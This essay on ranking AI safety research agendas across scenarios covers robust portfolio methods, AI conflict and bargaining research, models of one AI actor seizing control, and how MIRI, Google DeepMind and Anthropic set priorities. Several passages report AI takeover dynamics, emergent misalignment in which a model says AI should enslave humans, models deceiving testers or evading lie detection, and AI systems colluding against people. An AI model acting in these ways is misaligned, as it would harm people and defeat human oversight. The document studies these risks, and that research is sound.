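*Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis* (Baker, Bosetti and Salo, 2020) presents a way to use conflicting estimates without averaging them. The method discards a portfolio only if another one does better according to every group of experts. It then looks for investments that appear in all the remaining portfolios, since people can agree on those without settling whose estimates are right.

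*Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust* (Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff, 2023) extended the method to disagreements between climate models. Five technologies with three funding levels each gave 243 possible portfolios. The researchers combined three sets of expert estimates with three models of climate damage to get nine views of the future, and repeated the analysis under three climate policies.

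| Climate policy | Portfolios remaining out of 243 |
|---|---|
| Carbon tax starting at $125 a tonne | 16 |
| Carbon tax starting at $50 a tonne | 37 |
| No limit on emissions | 56 |

Under the highest tax, all 16 remaining portfolios included high funding for solar power and for electricity from plant material, while the right amount for nuclear power depended heavily on the damage model. Four portfolios remained under all three policies. Under the highest tax, giving the nine views equal weight selects one of those four, and choosing the portfolio with the smallest worst-case regret selects another. The scenario therefore mattered, but some choices were good in every scenario. High funding for solar power and electricity from plant material was also easier to agree on because it was cheap, at about $50 million a year for both, compared with $178 million for nuclear power alone.

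*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. Simple models based on past trends did better than the experts, and all the methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. If energy experts can be that overconfident about technologies with decades of cost data, a factor of 3 may be too small an error to assume for the tractability of AI conflict research.

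In the invented example, conflict research is better if the right count is 200 and alignment is better if it is 4,000, so Baker and colleagues' method wouldn't settle the choice. Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* that when nobody can reliably quantify the uncertainty, it is often best to spread money across all the options until more information arrives. A funder who can pay for only one team can't do that alone, but can find out what other funders are supporting and choose the agenda that would make the combined portfolio more balanced.

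## Is AI conflict research worth doing if one actor gains control?

The invented example assumed that AI conflict research achieves nothing in a unipolar scenario. The main organisation behind this research has several reasons to disagree, some much stronger than others.

### What the Center on Long-Term Risk wants to prevent

The Center on Long-Term Risk, the British charity behind Clifton's 2020 agenda, tries to reduce "s-risks", which are risks of suffering vast enough to be significant even compared with all the suffering otherwise expected in the future. An AI system that was merely indifferent to people would have little reason to keep them alive and miserable. But a system seeking a concession from someone who cares about suffering could threaten to cause a great deal of it, then carry out the threat to stay credible.

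In a later overview of its work, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists five reasons why intelligent systems might fight even though fighting is wasteful. They might misjudge each other's strength or resolve, be unable to trust an agreement, mistake an innocent act for an attack, make incompatible commitments, or want to do harm for its own sake. Only the last would be a failure of alignment, so two AI systems could each do what their developers intend and still go to war for any of the other four reasons.

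Clifton's agenda calls conflict one of the most important, tractable and neglected sources of s-risk. That is a comparison with other sources of extreme suffering, such as sadism, and it leaves open how conflict research compares with alignment. The overview says more about each factor:

- **Importance:** The case is clearest for people who give priority to reducing suffering. Others still have reason to care, because conflict could cause extinction or waste much of what civilisation might have achieved.
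- **Tractability:** Preventing only the worst conflicts should be easier than getting AI to do everything people want. But general alignment work might turn out to be the best way to prevent conflict too. And if alignment has already failed, influencing how a misaligned system fights could be harder than aligning it would have been.
- **Neglectedness:** Very few people outside the Center do technical work on this.

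The agenda gives no probability for a unipolar or multipolar outcome. Clifton guesses that one dominant actor would be safer, but warns that research on the balance of power between states suggests a more complicated answer. The agenda leaves open which distribution of power is safest and whether anyone could bring it about without making an arms race worse. It also covers people using narrow but powerful AI tools, so it doesn't require several superintelligent systems to exist at once.

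### How likely is a single winner?

The simplest model in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's paper gives a single winner when

$$A<L+D$$

where $A$ is the leader's attack time, $L$ is the rival's lag and $D$ is the rival's defence time. The leader is certain to win if an attack takes less time than a defence, or less time than the lag. It may also win when neither is true. For someone who expects a lag of months and attacks that take days, the paper gives illustrative probabilities that add up to at least a 92 percent chance of a single winner.

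Small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer. With an average lag of 15 time units and an average defence time of 3, the chance of a single winner is 97 percent if an attack takes 10 units on average, and 3 percent if it takes 26. These figures assume the same spread around each average as in one of the paper's examples.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks will probably be faster than defences, at least at first. An attacker needs only one software flaw that the defender has missed, but with enough investment a defender might find nearly all such flaws. Two extensions of the model also make a multipolar outcome more likely. A leader facing many rivals has to defeat all of them, and a system that isn't sure it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack.

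They don't settle on an overall probability. Forethought's comparison of timelines implied a 5 to 40 percent chance of a multipolar outcome if there is no AI takeover, so a funder could reasonably consider a single winner more likely.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar outcome as long as lengthy wars between AI systems are rare, so they recommend making attackers lose more when an attack fails and giving defenders a head start, for example with software that finds and repairs its own flaws. They note that anyone who thinks a single winner is safer can reverse the recommendations.

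The model also assumes that AI systems don't bargain. A laggard gains little by making concessions if the leader can accept them and attack anyway. If conflict research made such bargains reliable, fewer leaders would attack and more futures would be multipolar. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would probably see that as a further benefit. On Clifton's first guess, it could be partly harmful because more rivals would survive to fight later.

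### A contested period before one actor wins

In this model, one actor gains control by attacking someone, so even a unipolar future starts with a conflict. The attack could be a quick cyberattack that disables a rival's computers and hurts nobody, or it could start a war between nuclear powers.

People outside the Center also work on this period. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to dominate the world with AI can expect rivals to sabotage its projects. Researchers on RAND's *Stability* project are developing strategies to prevent a great-power war over advanced AI.

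Conflict research can help only if the rivals are strong enough, for long enough, to do serious damage and to negotiate. The hardest problem is probably commitment. A leader might promise the laggard a tenth of the world's resources in return for peace, but nothing would make the leader keep the promise once it had won. Researchers could look for ways to verify such promises, or to build them into an AI system so that its owner couldn't easily remove them.

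Clifton's agenda also covers questions about deterrence in detail. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each has a reason to throw out the steering wheel first, as long as the other can see it happen. Close monitoring could reveal that a rival is building a doomsday device, but it also makes such a device more useful because, like throwing out the steering wheel, it deters others only if they know about it.

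This is the most credible way conflict research could matter in a unipolar scenario. It is also the least neglected, since governments and defence analysts already work on it. A specialist in AI conflict would probably add the most by working on questions specific to AI, such as whether one system could inspect another's code to check whether it will keep a promise.

### Threats by the losing side

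A side that expects to lose everything has a strong reason to threaten something terrible. If it carries out the threat, the damage could be permanent even if its opponent wins.

Much of the Center's recent work is on making failed bargaining less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands that half of the successor's values be its own, while the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. The device goes off because the demands are incompatible.

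Suppose instead that each system commits to a fallback if the other does too. They make the same demands as before, but if the talks fail, they both try to take over without doomsday devices. One of them may well win outright, which would make the future unipolar, but the research would still have prevented the worst outcome.

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an AI system's owner gives it, such as stopping anyone from pressing a harmless button. The system responds to threats to press the button as it would to threats against what its owner really values. A threatener then loses nothing by threatening to press the button instead, and nobody gets hurt if they carry out the threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries this with language models. One difficulty is that the threatener has to believe the system really has the surrogate goal.

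*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how such an agreement could work in a version of Chicken. If both players dare, each loses 9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Before playing, they agree to choose tokens marked "dare" or "swerve" and to let the tokens determine what they do. If both choose the "dare" token, a lottery gives a 5/12 chance that both dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, so each loses 2 on average instead of 9.

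Some payments between the players, and an extra move that one of them would never choose alone, change every original payoff $v$ to $0.5v+2.5$. A payoff of 5 stays the same and every lower one rises. Choosing between the tokens is strategically the same as choosing between the original moves, so the players have no reason to behave differently and don't need to agree on who would otherwise have backed down.

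All this relies on binding commitments that both sides can check. Enemies in the last weeks of a race for dominance may lack both the trust and the tools to make them. If they do have the tools, a method that researchers worked out years earlier could be much more useful than one invented during the crisis.

### Commitments and cruelty built into the winner

The Center's overview points out that even well-aligned early systems will face a bargaining problem when they design their successors, and may lock them into the wrong behaviour. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, before either can verify what the other has done.

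A sensible-looking safety rule could have a similar effect. If a company forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval, and a war then kills everyone who could approve, the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for cases where the AI can't reach any humans. This exception would be easy to write, but an AI that wanted to change its values for worse reasons might try to claim it.

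If one actor gains control, a bad bargaining rule does no further harm once that actor has nobody left to bargain with. The rule still matters if it causes a disaster during the contest for control, or if the winner later has to bargain with internal factions or another civilisation.

Even without rivals, a single controller that wanted to punish or humiliate others could cause enormous suffering because nobody could stop it. The Center's overview describes how evolution may have produced spite in humans, for example because harming others showed that someone was willing to accept losses in a dispute. AI systems trained by competing with each other might develop similar motives.

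Researchers can already study how harmful traits develop. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page includes work on emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on the narrow task of writing insecure code made it give malicious advice and say that AI should enslave humans. Some models gave misaligned answers in up to half of the cases tested. A technique called inoculation prompting makes an unwanted trait show up much less. Researchers tell the model to show the trait during training, then leave out that instruction when they use the model.

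Nobody knows whether such methods would still work on a system capable of taking over the world, but this part of the Center's work depends least on whether one actor or several gain control. However, it overlaps heavily with alignment research. A fully aligned AI that gained control wouldn't be cruel unless the people controlling it were. OpenAI and Anthropic also study emergent misalignment, so this work is less neglected than bargaining theory.

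### Factions within one system

A unipolar world could still contain disagreements. The actor in control might be a government whose ministries each use their own AI, or a system running millions of copies that slowly develop different aims. DiGiovanni gives the example of two systems negotiating over a successor, which could happen inside a single organisation.

Conflict between factions would be dangerous only if they had different goals and separate means of doing harm. Copies would have no reason to fight if they all wanted the same outcome, but they would if each wanted power for itself. A competent ruler would have good reason to prevent factions from acquiring their own weapons. If it failed, the world would no longer be unipolar, and ordinary conflict research would apply.

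The case for preparing now for conflict within a single controlling actor is weak, because that actor would know far more about its own structure than anyone does today and would have a strong incentive to stay unified. Today's research could still help developers check whether copies of a model stay consistent over long interactions, and could suggest rules for settling disputes between them.

### Distant civilisations

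A single ruler of Earth might one day meet an alien civilisation with comparable power. Some researchers also think it may be possible to cooperate with civilisations too far away ever to contact. If the universe contains many beings who reason much as we do, our decision to give some weight to their values is evidence that they are giving some weight to ours. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) argued in a fundraising appeal that, on this view, even aligned AI systems need to cooperate well with agents with different values.

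The stakes could be immense, because such dealings might affect far more than one planet. But the research matters only if the universe contains enough of these reasoners, their choices are linked to ours in the right way, and an AI system would handle the relationship badly unless someone prepared it. Even then, the actor in control could have thousands of years to study the problem before doing anything irreversible.

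Research today therefore matters mainly if an early system could make a mistake it can't undo. The Center has worked on an "overseer's manual" for preventing such mistakes. That seems reasonable for a few specialists to explore, but it seems a weak basis for ranking the whole agenda above alignment. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), whose four authors include Clifton and DiGiovanni, even argues for setting aside consequences when nobody can tell which option would improve them. They think this favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the far future.

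### Would a capable system need the help?

DiGiovanni accepts that advanced AI systems will likely use safe Pareto improvements by default. If there were an 80 percent chance of this, and using them would prevent the conflict, promoting them could prevent at most a fifth of the expected harm. The Center's overview also concedes that systems that badly want to avoid conflict may find good ways to bargain without help, while misaligned systems may not want to use such methods. These points leave research on bargaining methods a fairly narrow role, which is to help systems that would want a peaceful settlement but commit themselves too early, reason badly or run out of time.

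The overview gives several reasons not to leave the problem to more capable successors. Alignment may fail before anyone has trustworthy AI assistants to help. Developers might jump straight to very powerful systems, or competition might leave no time to think. These are good reasons while actors are still competing for control, but they are much weaker once one actor has won, because a secure winner can take as long as it likes to work on the problem.

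The contested period may also be shortest when one actor is most certain to win. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a long lag makes victory almost inevitable because the rival can barely compete when the attack comes. There may then be nobody to negotiate with and no threat worth making. The first two routes therefore matter most in unipolar futures that nearly became multipolar.

Conflict research can also backfire. If AI systems expect an agreement to make failed talks less harmful, they may demand more, as insured drivers may take more risks. This is a central unsolved problem in DiGiovanni's agenda. Better cooperation between AI systems could also help them collude against people. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes work on when efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them.

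### How small is the field?

Multi-agent safety is a small field, even with its joint funding call of up to $10 million, and research on bargaining and threats between powerful AI systems is a much smaller part of it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld cite four earlier papers on safe Pareto improvements, written by six people in total, including the two of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk wanted to raise $400,000, or 4 percent of the joint call's maximum, to meet its 2026 budget, and planned to spend much of it on other research. Of the eight fellows in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), six were studying the personalities of AI models, one was working on safe Pareto improvements, and one was working on broader strategy.

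A fair guess from these figures is that ten to twenty people work mainly on conflict between powerful AI systems. A group of ten that grew by 20 percent a year would do about 260 researcher-years of work in ten years, close to the 200 in the invented example.

This work is hard to separate from cooperative AI. Sauerberg presented it in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* seminars and also mentored the Center's fellow on safe Pareto improvements. A wider count would include researchers who study how AI agents negotiate, collude or fail to coordinate, and some of their work would help prevent wars. Few of them study extortion or doomsday threats, so the narrow problem can stay neglected while the wider field grows.

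### How the Center changed its plans

The 2020 agenda was broad enough to include the foundations of decision theory. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* (2025), Mia Taylor and Tristan Cook moved most of the research effort to experiments on language models. They reasoned that many promising ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government institutes and the wider safety community, so the Center needed expertise and relationships that those groups would value.

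The Center considered studying the personas that models adopt, how models behave in long interactions with each other, and how AI could help with strategy research. The second was closest to the 2020 agenda. The Center planned to choose based on tractability, the team's skills and opportunities to collaborate, and it later chose personas.

By the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk had two main agendas, personas and safe Pareto improvements. It said that malicious personas were an especially worrying kind of alignment failure for anyone concerned about extreme suffering, and that personas were a useful way to think about how training generalises. The year was also turbulent, with Clifton stepping down as executive director in January and Taylor, the research director, leaving in August.

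In February 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely. Participants from outside the Center stressed the need to clear up conceptual confusions and to test models for obviously bad behaviour. DiGiovanni's agenda followed in April, with plans to test whether models endorse commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, to persuade companies to keep the option open, and to prepare for AI to do some of the research. The personas team later narrowed its focus to malevolent personas. By the summer, the Center said very limited capacity was holding back work on safe Pareto improvements, and it set up a four-week course to find more people.

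The Center still considers the 2020 agenda influential. It explained these changes mostly by what a small team could achieve and whom it could influence, and didn't cite a new estimate of the chance of a multipolar world.

### Which factor matters most?

About 600 people did technical AI safety work in 2025. If ten people work on AI conflict, one more adds 10 percent to that field but only about 0.17 percent to technical safety as a whole, which is 60 times less. If we assume that doubling technical safety work would solve 3 percent of the technical safety problem, and that conflict research is useless in a unipolar scenario, we can roughly calculate when one more person would be equally valuable in either field. The table shows how much of the conflict problem doubling conflict research would have to solve in a multipolar scenario for that to be true.

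| Probability of a multipolar scenario | If stakes are equal | If conflict has a fifth of the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.125% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 1% | 5% |

Conflict research comes out ahead or level in every row if doubling the field would solve 5 percent of the conflict problem, as in the invented example, but behind in every row if doubling it would solve 0.1 percent. Both figures are believable, since ten more people might persuade the leading companies to avoid a disastrous commitment, or they might write papers that no powerful AI system ever needs.

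As in the invented example, counting more people would shrink the 60-fold advantage but should also raise the tractability estimate. Conflict research could help a single winner, mainly during the contested period and by preventing cruelty, which would lower the required figures somewhat.

The agenda's rank therefore depends most on tractability, especially on whether work done now will affect the behavior of much more capable systems. DiGiovanni's planned tests could provide some early evidence. If giving current models a short explanation of safe Pareto improvements stops them from making reckless commitments, a few people could achieve a lot by getting companies to include such an explanation in training. If the models still make reckless commitments, ten more researchers may not make much difference.

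## Has thinking in scenarios changed what organisations work on?

The Center on Long-Term Risk explained its changes of plan mostly by what a small team could achieve. Other organisations do use scenarios to explain their priorities, but usually without assigning them probabilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) covers three scenarios, which differ in how hard it is to make AI safe.

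| | Scenarios or assumptions | Factors discussed | Figures | Work favoured | Work given less attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A global halt, an American national project, light regulation or mutual sabotage | Mostly the value of each future, some tractability | Risks rated low, mid or high | Preparing for a halt | Light regulation and sabotage |
| Google DeepMind | Powerful AI possibly by 2030, with faster progress but no sudden jumps | Probability and tractability | No probabilities of its own | Safeguards that developers can add quickly | Slow foundational research |
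| Anthropic, 2023 | Safety is easy, intermediate or nearly impossible | Stakes and tractability | No probabilities for the scenarios | Work for the intermediate case | None named |

None of the three makes much of neglectedness.

### Why MIRI favours a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four scenarios and rates four risks in each, including "lock-in", which means getting stuck with harmful values or rulers. In the scenario MIRI favours, governments build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They could then halt work on the most advanced AI, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to continue safely. In the American national project, the United States races to build superintelligence and control AI development everywhere. Under light regulation, companies carry on much as they do now. The sabotage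 scenario resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

MIRI favours a halt because it thinks the other futures would be much worse. In the earlier formula for research that changes probabilities, this is a judgement about $W$, the value of the whole future in a scenario. Probability and tractability don't explain the choice. The team accepts that a halt doesn't have enough political support at present, considers the other scenarios relatively likely, and lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback of a halt.

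MIRI's table doesn't estimate how much research could raise the chance of a halt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent with a halt and 60 percent with a national project. Work that shifts one percentage point of probability from a national project to a halt lowers the overall risk by 0.5 points. If a national project has a 30 percent chance of happening, work that lowers its risk from 60 to 58 percent lowers the overall risk by 0.6 points. Someone could therefore agree with every rating in the table and still choose to work on making a national project safer. MIRI's agenda includes some research of this kind, such as how the people running the project could tell that their strategy had become too dangerous.

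The case for building an off switch is stronger than the case for a halt, because governments could build the switch without deciding to use it. The monitoring it involves could also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous AI. Some of MIRI's priority questions are useful in every scenario, including how to measure the American lead in AI and how much computing power the most advanced models need. A funder who thinks a halt is hopeless could still pay for that research.

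The scenarios probably helped MIRI organise its questions more than they changed its direction. MIRI began moving from alignment research to policy and communications in mid-2023, almost two years before it published the agenda.

### Safeguards that could be ready in time

Shah and colleagues find it plausible that by 2030 someone will develop AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, made up of safeguards that developers could quickly add to their current methods. They leave out foundational research that could take many years, even though they think it might eventually make AI safer.

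This argument is about tractability on different timelines, much like Greenblatt's case for short-timeline work. Both are weakened by the possibility that today's safeguards may not suit later systems.

Shah and colleagues write that if progress with today's methods stalls, much of their research becomes less relevant, but so does the danger it was meant to prevent. If a different kind of AI replaces today's, the danger remains but many of their plans no longer work. They argue that both scenarios are unlikely in the near future but give no probability for either.

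They also expect that AI could speed up AI research so much that people have little time to react, and safety researchers would then need AI's help to keep up. But they don't expect large, sudden jumps in ability without similarly large increases in computing power and research effort. This lets them test safeguards as models improve and postpone work on problems specific to superintelligence. If they are wrong about sudden jumps, some of the postponed work could come too late.

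They exclude accidental mistakes by AI because they think these are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. They also exclude harm from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, because preventing it often takes new norms or institutions, which are hard for an AI developer to create. Much of AI conflict research is about this kind of harm.

Foundations or governments might be better placed to create those institutions, so the exclusion is only weak evidence about what they should fund. Google DeepMind also helps fund the joint call for multi-agent safety research.

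### Anthropic's three scenarios and what came later

In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, the techniques it had in 2023 are already largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control AI much more capable than people, so nobody should build it. Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario, which fits the middle of the success curve.

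The most useful research depends on the scenario. If alignment is moderately easy, Anthropic expects to make progress by improving Constitutional AI, which trains models with AI feedback based on written principles. If it is moderately hard, mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a neural network, may be the most promising approach. In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would try to gather enough evidence to persuade the world to stop.

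Interpretability could also help reveal which scenario is real. A model that passes very hard behavioural tests might be aligned, or it might be deceiving the testers. The best and worst scenarios could therefore look the same until someone can examine the model's internals. This is a good reason to fund interpretability before anyone knows how hard alignment is.

Anthropic said it expected to shift resources as it learned more. Its researchers have since drawn different conclusions from the evidence. Evan Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that alignment could still be very hard, because current models are easy enough to understand that researchers haven't yet faced the hardest problems. In early 2024, Hubinger had estimated the chance that each of three causes of misalignment would prove catastrophic:

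- 5 to 10 percent for initial training on predicting text.
- 10 to 15 percent for later training that accidentally selects a misaligned persona.
- 20 to 25 percent for training on long-term goals in the real world, such as running a business, which could reward a model for seeking power.

By late 2025, Hubinger's estimate of the probability that predicting text would cause misalignment had fallen to 1 to 5 percent. This barely changed the priorities, since that cause already had the lowest estimate. Training on long-term goals remained the greatest concern, and Hubinger wanted to study it next by deliberately creating misaligned models. This was partly because such experiments were only just becoming possible, so the decision depended on tractability as well as probability.

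Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Over six months in 2025, Anthropic's models improved a great deal on automated tests in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike concludes that people only need to build AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to align superintelligence.

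Hubinger also wants to automate alignment research, but thinks people should keep working on the hardest problems themselves. One reason is that they may need to solve some of those problems before they can trust an automated researcher. A reader of Leike's essay adds that closely related models may make the same mistakes, with no independent group to catch them. A thousand automated researchers might then be much less useful than one would expect from their number.

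Anthropic also revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, partly because the political conditions it had hoped for didn't arrive (Anthropic, 2026). The original 2023 policy required stricter safeguards once models reached certain ability thresholds. Anthropic hoped governments would see the danger and help by the time the strictest safeguards became necessary. But governments acted slowly, and tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached a threshold.

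The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company acting alone. For example, RAND judged that protecting models from the most capable state hackers wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Tractability here depends on whether governments cooperate, and Anthropic changed its plans without publishing an estimate of how likely that is.

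### Ratings without scenarios

In 2022, Hendrycks co-wrote a post that rates AI safety problems without using scenarios. Each problem gets up to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. The post covers only problems that researchers can study through machine-learning experiments. Its four alignment problems are making AI avoid unnecessary power, making it honest, getting it to act ethically, and using it for research in moral philosophy. All four get three dots for both importance and neglectedness. Moral philosophy gets one dot for tractability, and the others get two.

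Using scenarios would probably lower the rating for work on avoiding unnecessary power. The post mentions the objection that no military would want such AI without international coordination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubling the work would solve 4 percent of the problem if countries coordinate and 0.5 percent in an arms race. If an arms race is 80 percent likely, expected tractability is only 1.2 percent. The stakes may also be higher in a race, which would make up for some of this, but only if someone uses the method.

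Honest AI would probably have the same priority whether one system dominates or several compete. In either case, a system that can't lie would be less able to hide plans for a takeover. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect honesty to help AI systems cooperate, which matters most when there are several of them. The difficulty of alignment would matter more, because a very capable system might learn to evade lie detection. The neglectedness rating is out of date. The post predicted that more researchers would soon take up the problem, and by 2026 Anthropic's automated researchers were reducing deception in small models.

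The value of work on moral philosophy might vary the most between scenarios. If the people or systems in power settle on permanent values soon after powerful AI arrives, better answers to ethical questions could be enormously valuable. They matter less if humanity has a long time to reflect first. But AI should also get better at philosophy as its general research ability improves. If short timelines make a hasty decision more likely, the stakes are highest when the work is least tractable, and multiplying the average ratings for importance and tractability would overstate its value.

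Avoiding power and honesty have identical ratings in the table. For someone who expects an arms race, honesty is probably the better choice.

### Looking for strategies that work everywhere

Convergence Analysis, a think tank, wants planners to rely less on predicting which scenario will happen. In *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, Katzke (2024) argues that neither AI experts nor skilled forecasters have a good enough track record for planners to rely on their predictions. Experts' answers change with the wording of the question, and by one analysis, forecasters in a 2019 tournament on AI did only slightly better than chance. Katzke therefore recommends testing each strategy against several plausible futures.

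*AI Clarity* (Bullock, Katzke and colleagues, 2024) turned thinking in scenarios into a research programme. The programme aimed to recommend strategies that best reduce existential risk "across all plausible scenarios". CFG's *The future of AI* similarly uses five scenarios to find policies that work in a range of futures.

This approach can favour an agenda that is mediocre in every scenario. In this invented example, agendas A and B each help in one scenario, and C helps a little in both.

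| Choice | Value in scenario 1 | Value in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda A | 10 | 0 |
| Agenda B | 0 | 10 |
| Agenda C | 3 | 3 |
| Half the money on A, half on B | 5 | 5 |

A funder who must choose one agenda will choose C if they want either the best worst case or the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between an agenda's value and the best agenda's value in the same scenario. But C never has the highest expected value, because one scenario must have a probability of at least 50 percent, and the agenda for that scenario therefore has an expected value of at least 5.

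Splitting the money between A and B also beats C in both scenarios, even if returns don't diminish. A funder with enough money should therefore look for robustness across its grants as a whole, since each grant can be specialised. But some agendas that help in every scenario are still worth choosing. For example, if C were worth 6 in both scenarios, it would have the highest expected value of the three agendas unless one scenario's probability exceeded 60 percent.

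Scenario planning can't entirely avoid probabilities. Convergence Analysis acknowledges that most strategies will work in only some scenarios, and that planners then have to decide which scenarios are more likely. Even calling a scenario "plausible" requires some judgement of its probability.

The number of scenarios can also become unmanageable. One study that Katzke reviews used 14 features of the future, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios. It used expert forecasts to find four representative ones, so these are only as reliable as the forecasts. Another study avoided examining 486 combinations by considering nearly all its features separately, which can miss important interactions. For example, faster AI progress might be good if alignment is easy and disastrous if it is hard.

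Katzke more modestly suggests using scenarios to decide which questions to forecast. This helps most when the best strategy differs between scenarios.

### Has a number ever changed the order?

None of these organisations reports a case where quantified estimates for each scenario moved one agenda above another. Funders may have private examples, since some collect relevant figures. For instance, tlevin took multipliers for different timelines from an internal Coefficient Giving survey.

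Scenario planning has somewhat influenced how people frame the choices. In its review of 2024, Convergence Analysis describes a comparison of three governance strategies across different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty. MIRI's team names that comparison as one of the two earlier works most similar to its own agenda. Convergence Analysis also began exploring what to do if artificial general intelligence arrives within five years, because ordinary academic research, advocacy and think-tank work might no longer be effective.

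The closest public example of a changed ranking is in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research by four and a half months to free resources for a long list of more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also become sceptical that isolated computer networks, one of the ambitious ideas, would be feasible within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. Someone who expected powerful AI to take ten years could reasonably have kept the original order.
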